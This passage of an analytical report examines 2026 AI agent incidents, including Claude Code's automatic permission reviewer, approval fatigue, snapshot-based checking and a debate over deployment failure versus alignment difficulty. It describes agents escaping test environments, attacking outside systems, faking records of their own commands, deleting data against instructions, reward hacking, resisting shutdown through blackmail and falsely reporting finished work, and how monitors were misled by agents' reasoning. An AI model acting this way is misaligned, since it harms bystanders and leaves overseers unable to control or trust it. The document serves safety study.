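Asking a person before each risky step should stop any harm that the person can recognise from the approval prompt. It fails when a script hides what a command does, when the person doesn't know which object is the right one, or when they approve without really reading the prompt.

Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts when Anthropic first described its automatic reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. These rates don't by themselves prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts if only one in 1,000 were dangerous.

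Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

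The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than an owner would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, the habit of clicking through prompts after seeing too many. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. Some of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but people seem to read plans more closely than individual prompts.

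### A second model as reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode has a second language model review risky actions. The reviewer makes a quick first check that errs towards blocking, then checks anything flagged more slowly, writing out its reasoning. It doesn't check file reads, or edits to files inside the project folder. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the reviewer blocked the agent from assigning a role with full control of the account.

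The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Anthropic's later experiments support this choice. A different monitor, which read the agent's reasoning, flagged only about 1 per cent of Claude Mythos 5's actions during its attack, because the monitor accepted the agent's reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

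Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real overeager actions, and it let 17 per cent through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated the user's vague consent as covering all the damage. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

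Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found much higher rates on tasks with deliberately unclear limits. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling processes and deleting old files. In one, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent deleted a colleague's.

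| Test | Who reviewed | Harmful or out-of-scope actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| One clearly dangerous command | Paid testers | 86.4% |
| One clearly dangerous command | Claude Code's reviewer | 11% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Claude Code's reviewer | 17% |
| Jobs with unclear limits | Three products' reviewers | 54–93% |
| The same actions, with the limits stated | Three products' reviewers | 8–26% |

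On the unclear jobs, the reviewers barely distinguished authorised actions from out-of-scope ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7 per cent of the out-of-scope actions and 10 per cent of the authorised ones. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It reduced them for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block.

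This happened because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Calling these the reviewers' errors is a little harsh, since a human stranger would have lacked the same information. Once Yang and colleagues added the limits to the requests, the reviewers wrongly approved far fewer actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. In 384 new runs with the limits stated, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

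Those statements were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users seldom write such complete ones. Naming the exact targets is an easier remedy. At most 3 per cent of requests that did so led to an out-of-scope proposal, compared with 31 to 75 per cent of the vaguest requests.

Even a reviewer that has been told the limits can miss a wrong target if it can't see the output of earlier commands. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. In tests of a common reviewing procedure with the limits stated, reviewers approved 60 per cent of the wrong cancellations without that output and 4 per cent with it. Anthropic withholds such output from its reviewer because an attacker could hide instructions in it. It has since made exceptions, such as showing the reviewer which work is unsaved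 before a command that could discard it.

A reviewer can also detect a problem and still approve the action. Codex's reviewer rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. It approved 16 of 30 out-of-scope actions that it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

### What reviewers would have done in the real incidents

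Anthropic replayed its three main cybersecurity incidents through auto mode's reviewer, which had been switched off for the exercises. The reviewer would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's and 7 per cent of the internal research model's. The research model's figure may be so low because its run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the reviewer had instructions not to block intended exercises.

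Auto mode hands control back to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and that person still has to read the prompt. If every action had the same independent chance of denial, Mythos 5 would have reached that point after about 7 actions on average, Opus 4.7 after about 11, and the internal model after nearly 290, by which time it might have done the damage. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally abandoned the real target after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

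OpenAI reports that Codex's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also found, in a preliminary result, that attacks on infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold with its production instructions and harness, compared with a baseline that used the brief, generic instructions it gives research models. Part of the reduction presumably comes from the model obeying better instructions, and that part would depend on the model's cooperation in a way that a permission limit doesn't.

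### Reviewing effects instead of commands

Wu and colleagues address the "make clean" problem by running the command before deciding whether to keep its changes. Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

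On 682 tasks in which the obvious approach does harm, 6.7 per cent of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent for six existing systems. Wu and colleagues also built 102 tasks in which a tool that looks harmless destroys a file, and paired each with a harmless task that uses the same request and command. Caper let harm through in 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0 per cent of the harmless ones. The existing systems let harm through in at least 35.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks, and those that read only text tended to block both tasks in a pair or neither.

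This is the most direct remedy for actions that are permitted but affect the wrong object, because the record would show that a source file had become empty. The reviewing model would still have to judge whether the user minded. The snapshot covers only the workspace, so Caper has to block outgoing connections and can't be used for tasks that need to send something.

### Undo and backups

Backups are the most dependable safeguard when an agent takes a permitted action on the wrong object, such as deleting the wrong file. They can restore any file the agent destroys, including one that nobody thought to protect, whereas approval only works if the reviewer recognizes the harmful action in advance.

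The backup must be somewhere the agent can't reach, though. The agent at PocketOS could reach the backup, while the one in Baude's case couldn't. A delay before deletion becomes final offers similar protection, but only if it applies to every way of deleting the data, which Railway's delay didn't.

Someone also has to notice the loss while it can still be undone. Suppose a company keeps daily backups for 30 days, and an agent empties a file while correctly completing its task. If the owner first opens the file 40 days later, every remaining backup contains the empty version. Such delays are especially likely when the agent completes its task, because the owner has no reason to look for damage. Anthropic lets edits in the project folder skip its reviewer because users can check them through version control, but users can't check untracked files this way.

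Actions that can't be undone need a check beforehand. *Small agents should know what their tools do* separates changes that somebody can correct later, such as moving a calendar event, from those that nobody can reverse. It puts sending an email in the second group, even though the mailbox only gains a message, because the recipients have read it. Payments also belong in that group. Similarly, removing Mythos 5's malicious code from the public registry did not help the systems that had already run it.

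### Why users widen access

Every limit also blocks some useful work. A sandbox must be configured for each new tool, and tasks that need the network break the isolation, so Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving agents unrestricted access to their files and constantly being asked for approval.

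Many users choose to give agents more access. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic considers many of these rules nearly equivalent to allowing everything. About 62 per cent had bypassed prompts or told the program to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned that people apply protection correctly only when it is easy to use. If users switch off a strict default in the first week, it may protect them less than a looser one they would have kept.

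Auto mode is an attempt at such a default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions now start in it on every plan. While it is on, it ignores users' broadest permission rules. On ordinary traffic inside Anthropic, it wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of actions, and a blocked agent can usually find another route. On Yang and colleagues' unclear jobs, however, Claude Code's reviewer blocked 37 per cent of legitimate actions, enough to tempt users to turn it off.

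Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of manual approval sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who they were and what they were doing. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. It still recommends that a person review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

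## The argument that these are deployment failures

Narrower access, isolated workspaces and separate backups would have prevented or limited many of the accidents that people have reported. Many security practitioners therefore call the accidents deployment failures, meaning faults in the access, environment, supervision or backups that people gave the agent, as opposed to faults in the model. Their argument is strongest when it has three premises:

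1. In the reported cases, the agent had access it didn't need, or it ran in an environment that people had set up wrongly.
2. Without that access or mistake, the harm would not have happened.
3. When a harm has several causes, the one to blame is the one that people could have removed reliably and cheaply.

If all three are true, the incidents call for better engineering and reveal little about alignment.

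The PocketOS incident is the strongest case for this argument. Limiting what the agent's token allowed, delaying deletions or storing the backups elsewhere would each have prevented the loss or made it much smaller, and all three were ordinary practice. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what in the model's training led it to delete a volume to solve a login problem, let alone how to remove it. Investigators often blame the cause that someone could have fixed. For example, they blame a house fire on a faulty wire rather than on oxygen, because an electrician could have replaced the wire.

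### Who holds it

Some security companies accept the whole argument. Obsidian Security's *The Frontier Models Were Doing Their Jobs* denies that OpenAI's or Anthropic's incident involved an alignment failure, and Bitdefender writes that the Hugging Face attack "wasn't the fault of the AIs". Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio, one of the security executives quoted in *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026), said that the PocketOS agent "guessed wrong with root access", and that the real question was why anyone had given it production credentials without a circuit breaker. Anthropic at first took a milder version of this view of its own incidents, but has since revised its diagnosis.

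In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Vivek Haldar makes a weaker claim, that the attack was a systems problem "more than" an alignment problem. OpenAI's agents could insert fake tool calls into the record of their own actions, so he recommends keeping that record where an agent can't rewrite it. He also asks why nobody was monitoring the network traffic, as any team that runs servers routinely does. He advises examining the harness closely before turning to an alignment explanation, which leaves open the possibility of a fault in the model.

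The computer scientists Cal Newport and Oren Etzioni also criticise how companies ran the agents, but for nearly the opposite reason to Obsidian. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls it "spectacularly negligent" to let such agents run for days unwatched. He thinks they are dangerous because language models produce plausible plans whether or not the plans respect human norms, and because later training is much too crude to instil those norms. He therefore thinks it is a bad idea to let agents carry out such plans on their own at all, and would prefer companies to build AI in other ways. Etzioni, writing in GeekWire, argues that perfect alignment is unachievable, so people should limit what an agent can access instead of trying to shape its goals. Both distrust the model itself, so neither supports the conclusion that the incidents reveal little about alignment.

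Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that very basic engineering would have prevented the attack. She also blames OpenAI for training its agents to attack systems and to collaborate. But a mistake in training produces a fault in the model, so it isn't a deployment failure, and an incident can be an alignment failure even when people are entirely to blame for it.

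The same distinction applies to legal responsibility. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. His position is sensible because a company, unlike an agent, can pay damages, but it doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did. As Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out, a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them.

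Security practitioners also disagree. Of the executives Alger quotes, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls the PocketOS deletion an access control failure but adds that bad credentials alone don't explain it. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace calls it the predictable result of systems that put finishing a task ahead of its consequences. Both still want limits that an agent can't ignore.

### Did the agents have access they didn't need?

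Obsidian attributes both companies' incidents to misconfigured access. That is accurate for Anthropic, whose models found an internet connection that should have been closed, but OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* treats these as different classes of failure but recommends tighter controls for both. Configuring access correctly can't remove an unknown flaw, though better monitoring might have caught the agents using it.

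The first premise is harder to defend when an agent does harm using only the access its job required. Claude couldn't have renumbered William Baude's pages without permission to change his files.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests are a more serious example, because the institute gave the agents internet access on purpose and they didn't have to escape from anything to misuse it. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, reports that the institute ran one exercise 122 times with several models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. These included a campaign to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into approving malicious code.

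Bhushan explains that the agents' capabilities were broader than their intended authority. This makes the first premise true again, but almost trivial. Any agent that oversteps must have been able to do something it wasn't supposed to do, so the premise would hold for every overeager action, however sensible the agent's access was.

Other cases could support either side. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent began deleting emails and continued when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. The job included deleting emails once she approved, so the agent would have needed permission to delete them.

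But software could have withheld the permission until then. The system also seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it compressed her large inbox to fit the model's working memory. If so, defenders of the argument can fairly call this a fault in the harness.

### Two ways to prevent the same harm

The second premise is usually true, and Anthropic accepts it for its four incidents. But the same reasoning applies to the model. If a harm requires both an open internet connection and a model that would attack strangers, removing either one prevents it.

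Anthropic's simulated replication shows how much the model matters, because it kept the exercise the same and changed only the model. At the rates it found, replacing Claude Mythos 5 with Claude Opus 5 would reduce the number of runs with severe harm from about 82 in 100 to about 31.

These figures also support the defenders. Even Claude Opus 4.6 caused severe harm in about a fifth of runs, so changing the model reduced the problem but didn't remove it. In the real incidents, a closed connection would have protected every outsider, whichever model was running.

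Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) objects that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". Defenders of the argument can agree but reply that nobody needs to know why. Etzioni compares limits on an agent to a circuit breaker, which cuts the power without identifying the cause of a surge. The argument then depends on its third premise, that fixing the limits was easier and more reliable than fixing the model.

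### Which cause was easier to remove?

Several of the fixes were easy. Anthropic suggested in July that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Testers can also quickly check whether a machine is online. Checking whether a model is reckless is much harder, and Anthropic's tests before release didn't show how reckless Mythos 5 was.

Etzioni adds that a model that behaves well on 99.9 per cent of its tasks will still commit thousands of violations a day if it does millions of tasks a day. Five million tasks would produce 5,000 violations.

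But the people who set limits make mistakes too. In spring 2026, before it learned of its incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside suppliers. The earliest of its four incidents dates from January, but nobody noticed until late July that any of these evaluations had internet access. A gap like this is easy to close once somebody has found it, but trying to find every gap in advance takes a lot of work and can still miss some.

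Fixing the model also took a lot of work. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as reward hacking. Its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings, and some faulty tasks stayed in use. So the third premise holds as a comparison, at least for known gaps, because closing a network connection is easier than retraining a model and the result is easier to check.

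It doesn't follow that the model should get no attention. Suppose the model attempts something harmful on one task in 1,000, and the limits around it fail to stop one attempt in 1,000. If these failures are independent, five million tasks will lead to about

$$5{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 5$$

accidents. Halving either failure rate halves the number of accidents. In practice, the failures often aren't independent. A vague request can mislead both the agent and the model that reviews its actions, and a capable agent may search for the weak point in its limits, as OpenAI's agents did. Both make accidents more common than the calculation suggests.

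Limits also make agents less useful. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes the best agents as carrying out long tasks on their own by using tools and outside services. An agent without any of this access would be safer, but there would be little reason to use it. Etzioni concedes that limits "cost something". The AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access because it couldn't otherwise measure what they could do, and it now requires a justification for such access.

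When broad access is justified, removing it is no longer an easy fix, and the outcome depends much more on how the model uses it. This is a good reason to accept Anthropic's position that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail".

Some easy fixes, such as written rules, work only if the model follows them. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Evan Peña of the security startup Armadin describes an agent that tried to break out of its virtual machine during a basic hacking exercise. Armadin then added guardrails, rules of engagement and more context. In Anthropic's reruns, a strongly worded prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 completely, while a reminder about scope lost much of its effect on Mythos 5 within a few turns.

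### Junior staff and dangerous machines

One reply in defence of the argument compares the agent to a junior employee. If a new employee deletes the live database, a good manager asks why somebody so inexperienced had the access to do it, and should fix that access whatever the employee was thinking.

That is right about access, but the employee's conduct still matters. A manager would treat an employee who made a typing mistake differently from one who ran into a login problem, took a key from an unrelated file and deleted a storage volume without asking. Scale also matters, because a careless employee works for one company, while copies of the same model work for thousands.

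Newport uses the comparison against the agents, arguing that a junior engineer asked to hack a test server would understand that stealing the answers defeats the purpose, whereas a language model may treat theft as another plausible plan. Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, rejects the comparison because nobody can fire an agent or make it answer to a regulator. That is a good reason to hold the agent's owner responsible, but it is also a reason to want an agent that needs less correction.

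Other defenders compare agents to dangerous machines or animals. Newport argues that someone who straps a weedwhacker to a dog shouldn't complain that the dog has "gone rogue" if it jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars. Khlaaf, who has audited nuclear plants, told PBS that a runaway reactor shows that people were negligent, not that the reactor was intelligent.

These comparisons are a good answer to headlines about rebellious machines but a weaker answer to the claim that the models were misaligned, because a model can fail to do what people intend without malice or any goal of its own. An agent can also look for a way around its safeguards, which an electrical surge can't do with a circuit breaker, so agents get harder to contain as they become more capable.

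The nuclear comparison even supports studying the model. Chernobyl's reactor tended to produce more power as its cooling water boiled away, which made the operators' mistakes far more dangerous. Most other reactors tend to lose power in that situation. Better supervision might have prevented the disaster, but engineers still had good reason to study the reactor's design.

### Where to act first

Haldar's advice holds despite these objections. A company can narrow a token's permissions without waiting for a better model, and doing so also limits the damage from attackers and honest mistakes. Many practitioners who put such controls first still care how the model behaves. Sophos, for example, wants hard controls wherever possible but values a model's own guardrails as a further layer of defence.

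The conclusion about alignment doesn't follow. What to fix first depends on the cost and reliability of each fix, while what a model is like depends on how it behaves when it has the chance to do harm. The essayist Venkatesh Rao makes a similar point about the Hugging Face attack. If ordinary security controls prevent a repeat, that will show the controls can constrain such agents, but it won't settle what the agents were doing.

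A narrower version of the conclusion may still be true of OpenAI's incident. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who suspects that some of the models involved had received no alignment training. If he is right, their behaviour is poor evidence that such training fails, though he isn't sure that training would have prevented the attack. His suspicion doesn't apply to Anthropic's models, which had kept their ordinary safety training.

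Since the PocketOS accident, Railway has added a delay to deletions like the one that destroyed the database. The delay gives its customers time to undo a deletion, whichever model their agents use. But it doesn't make an agent less likely to take a key from an unrelated file, and other providers may not have one.

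## The argument that they show alignment to be hard

Several writers think the incidents show how hard it is to train an agent not to touch things it shouldn't, though they don't all mean the same thing by "hard".

### Three meanings of "hard"

Alignment could be hard because nobody can fully state what they want, because training doesn't reliably make a model act on what it knows people want, or because developers can't tell whether the training worked. An incident can support one of these claims without supporting the others.

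The security experts Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, compare agents to the genies of folklore, who grant wishes as worded rather than as intended. An agent asked to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan. They call this gap between wording and intent the "Genie coefficient". The comparison fits Claude Opus 4.7's intrusion fairly well, since its prompt didn't specify which systems were in scope, and a clear prohibition stopped it in reruns.

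It fits the attack on Hugging Face less well. Schneier and Raghavan write that the model took its goal of a high score literally. But the exercises asked for a particular method, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task. An agent that knows what its instructions mean and does something else has a different fault, which clearer instructions may not fix.

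Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, blames training in *The Hugging Face Incident*. Early language models mostly imitated text. Companies then trained them to complete tasks such as coding and hacking, and Alexander argues that this gave them goals based on success: finishing the task in front of them, repeating whatever worked before, and gaining abilities that help with tasks in general. In a harmless example of repeating what worked, GPT-5.1 silently opened a calculator and added 1 and 1 on about 5 per cent of unrelated requests. Training had apparently rewarded it for using the calculator.

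Specifying a task and training a model to do it overlap, because the program that scores the task in training also defines what the developers want. If that program gives full marks for a workaround, the developers have specified the task badly and are training the model to use the workaround.

The best source on verification is Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who did most of the transcript analysis for the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He concluded that nobody has a good way to understand what large groups of agents are doing. The investigators relied on AI models to read over a thousand very long transcripts, and those models often missed key details or were overconfident. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had been faking records of their own commands. Wijk and colleagues found faked records in about 7 per cent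 of the transcripts.

| Incident | Which claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 copied a real company's records | Hard to specify, since a clear prohibition stopped it |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hard to train in, since agents knew the attack was out of scope; hard to verify, since investigators struggled to reconstruct it |
| Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code | Hard to train in; also hard to verify, since tests before release hadn't shown how reckless it was |
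| An agent deleted PocketOS's database | Unclear, since nobody knows what it took the volume to be |
| A script followed links and deleted 48,000 files | Probably none, since the agent seems to have misunderstood the disk |

### The argument

The strongest version combines points from several writers:

1. Some agents could tell that people wouldn't want what they were doing.
2. Their developers had strong reasons to prevent it and had tried.
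3. The problem persists as models improve, or its worst cases grow graver.
4. Methods that fail when little is at stake will not suffice when a great deal is.

If all four are true, it is hard to make a model act on what it knows people want, and it will still be hard when mistakes do far more harm. The argument is mainly about training, but it also involves verification because developers can't fix what they don't notice.

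### Plain error or the wrong aim?

There is good evidence that some agents could tell. Besides the statements about scope, one of OpenAI's agents noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and decided to continue. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none did. But they checked for awareness in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so the share of agents that knew is uncertain.

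Many of the everyday accidents look like plain mistakes, but *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* argues that such mistakes can come from a wrong goal as well as from a lack of skill. Its example is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone might be unable to aim, or it might aim perfectly but have learned to shoot anyone in a hat, because every soldier in its training data wore one and every civilian was bareheaded. Better technology would make the drone safer if the problem were its aim, but more dangerous if the problem were its goal.

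The essay puts many coding accidents in the same class as the hat-shooting drone. It argues that Claude Code is capable of not deleting files, but training taught it to make tests pass, which isn't quite what users want. It explains invented facts the same way, saying that training rewards a model for guessing, because guesses are sometimes right, but not for admitting ignorance.

This argument assumes too quickly that an agent that can avoid a harm in general could also have avoided it on a particular occasion. A good surgeon can avoid cutting an artery but may still cut one by accident. The agent that deleted 48,000 files could have left them alone, but apparently it didn't know where the links led. The essay concedes that an agent sincerely trying to help may not understand that the user wants to keep the files, and such an agent is closer to the drone that can't aim.

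A different objection, from a reader's comment below *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, is that if any departure from ideal behaviour counts as misalignment, then so does every bug in ordinary software, and the word no longer identifies a new kind of risk. The reader would reserve the word for machines that behave as if they were hostile. That seems too narrow, since it would exclude an agent that knowingly attacks strangers to pass a test. But the objection is fair against a loose version of the argument that counts every failure to do what people intend, whatever the system was trying to do. Under that definition, the incidents would show only that software is hard to get right.

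One easy way to test whether an agent was able to recognise its failure is to ask it. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Greenblatt describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models often skipped the trickiest parts and then reported that they had finished. When he asked whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically said at once that they hadn't. So they could recognise the omission, although he isn't sure that this knowledge affected what they did while they were working.

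Greenblatt calls this misalignment "in a mundane behavioral sense". He suspects that the models try to look successful, through a jumble of habits that were rewarded in training. He thinks overeager actions, such as using keys they shouldn't, probably have a similar cause, though he saw fewer of those. He also admits that for many of his examples it isn't clear how much is misalignment and how much is lack of ability.

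The claim that some agents could tell therefore still holds, but fewer cases support it than people usually cite. The support comes from the cybersecurity incidents and observations like Greenblatt's, while most of the cases of deleted folders add little.

### How hard did the developers try?

Developers had reasons to prevent this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company paused training after the attack. Such a pause is expensive. Agents that oversell their work are also less useful to the companies that build them. Greenblatt writes that neither training a model's character nor inoculation prompting overcomes these faults in practice. Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that a bad behaviour is allowed in that exercise, so that it doesn't learn the behaviour as a general habit.

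It is less certain that OpenAI had tried to align the models, because Buck Shlegeris suspects that some of those in the Hugging Face attack had received no alignment training. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that this is a guess, because OpenAI had said only that it left off its usual filters for hacking requests. The doubt also doesn't apply to every agent, since according to Wijk and colleagues, about 5 per cent of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product. But the large majority came from a research model whose training outsiders know little about.

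OpenAI's response was also late. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In June, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they decided not to stop the run. Because OpenAI carried on after seeing a warning, these events don't show that the problem is hard to fix when a company tries.

The argument is stronger for Anthropic's models, which had kept their ordinary safety training. Even so, 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's tests came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to a finding quoted in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). But Anthropic had left out some of its exercises in accepting failure when it trained Mythos 5, so it had tried to align the model without using every method it had.

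OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls "a very good admission and change". But he doesn't accept that the attack can be dismissed as carelessness. OpenAI describes it as an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Mowshowitz answers that large collections of training tasks will always include some broken ones, and that companies make models persistent on purpose. He thinks a plan for alignment has to work even when ordinary mistakes keep happening.

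This is the best reply to the charge that the effort was small or late, but it shows only that alignment is hard for companies that work quickly and make mistakes, as all of them do. No incident can show that alignment would be hard for a patient developer with clean training tasks, because no such developer has built a frontier model. Greenblatt isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if the rewards in today's training tasks were perfect.

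Mowshowitz also expects OpenAI's practice of correcting one behaviour at a time to stop working as models get more capable, and has more hope for Anthropic's attempt to give its models good values and judgement. The writer Fiora Starlight, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, also thinks OpenAI's approach produces worse results than Anthropic's. Better methods may exist, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 had the worst record in the institute's tests, which is some evidence against their view.

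### Fewer failures, larger failures

Before July, some alignment researchers had been growing more hopeful. In January 2026 Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote *Alignment is not solved*, with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". Early in 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo, because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were lying and hacking their tests, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

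Leike's evidence of improvement comes from automated audits, in which one model sets up a scenario and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test, and another model grades the result. Claude's scores improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google improved too. Anthropic made some extra training examples and scoring data to deal with blackmail and similar behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike's main lesson was that simple interventions work very well.

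That is strong evidence against the claim that training can't change these behaviours, but weaker evidence that training fixes problems nobody has tested for. Anthropic aimed the new data at a known problem, and the score for that problem fell. A few months later, Mythos 5 did badly in a situation that the company's pre-release tests hadn't included. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* suspects that the faults of Anthropic's models are just harder to spot, and wants outsiders to confirm that the company isn't in effect training its models to pass its own alignment tests.

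Since the attack, optimists have mostly stressed how artificial the test conditions were. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) compares the tests to crashing cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes and then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. He is a commentator, not an AI researcher, but such attacks dropped sharply under OpenAI's production instructions and harness, which gives him some support. The comparison works less well for alignment. Seatbelts limit the harm from a crash, but the alignment dispute is about how the model itself behaves, and removing safeguards is a reasonable way to find out. Unlike a crash test, the attack also affected outsiders.

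Schneier and Raghavan also expect improvement. They point out that models have become much better at resisting prompt injection, and think companies will compete to avoid genie-like behaviour once there is a score for it. Overeager-Bench, which appeared two months before their essay, already measures at least part of whether a system does what its user meant, although they write that nothing does yet.

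Newer models do overstep less on several tests, though not on all of them. The usual reply is that the rate is only half of what matters:

$$\text{expected damage per run} = \text{chance of a failure} \times \text{average damage when it happens}$$

If a new model fails a tenth as often but each failure does 50 times the damage, expected damage is five times higher. In a later part of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt guesses that roughly this happened with Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks it behaves somewhat better than earlier models on average, but the worst things it might do are worse because it is more capable. He based this guess on Anthropic's published reports and had not used the model.

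Ajeya Cotra of METR, who investigated the Hugging Face attack with Greenblatt, gives the most alarming account of the trend in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Six months earlier, a typical known case of cheating was one agent editing a test so it would pass. In July, over 1,000 agents ran research projects together for days to fool a scoring program. She had expected a few separate escapes, and says the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" from those earlier cheats to an AI takeover. She fears that another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company, which she thinks they will probably be able to do within six months.

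Her comparison shows that the worst known case became much more serious, but it is less clear how much of the change came from the models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many with impossible tasks, on a system that accidentally let them exchange messages. The agents of early 2026 might have done something similar in the same position, though less skilfully. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a trend that rests on one extreme event is hard to extrapolate.

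The damage has been modest so far, which some people find reassuring. Replying to the economist Tyler Cowen in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines a patient with early cancer who decides it can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough. Alexander is right that a first case can be much milder than later ones. But doctors know from millions of patients how cancer develops, while people still disagree about how misalignment develops as models improve, and the comparison can't settle that disagreement.

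Greenblatt's forecast is more mixed than his title suggests. In April he gave a 70 per cent chance that the faults he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45 per cent chance that they would almost disappear. He expects them to last longest in work that is hard to check, such as research on which experts disagree. This view is hard to test, because better scores on checkable tasks wouldn't count against it. But it has some evidence behind it, since he noticed the faults when he later found that the models had done much less than they claimed.

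### From cheating on tests to higher stakes

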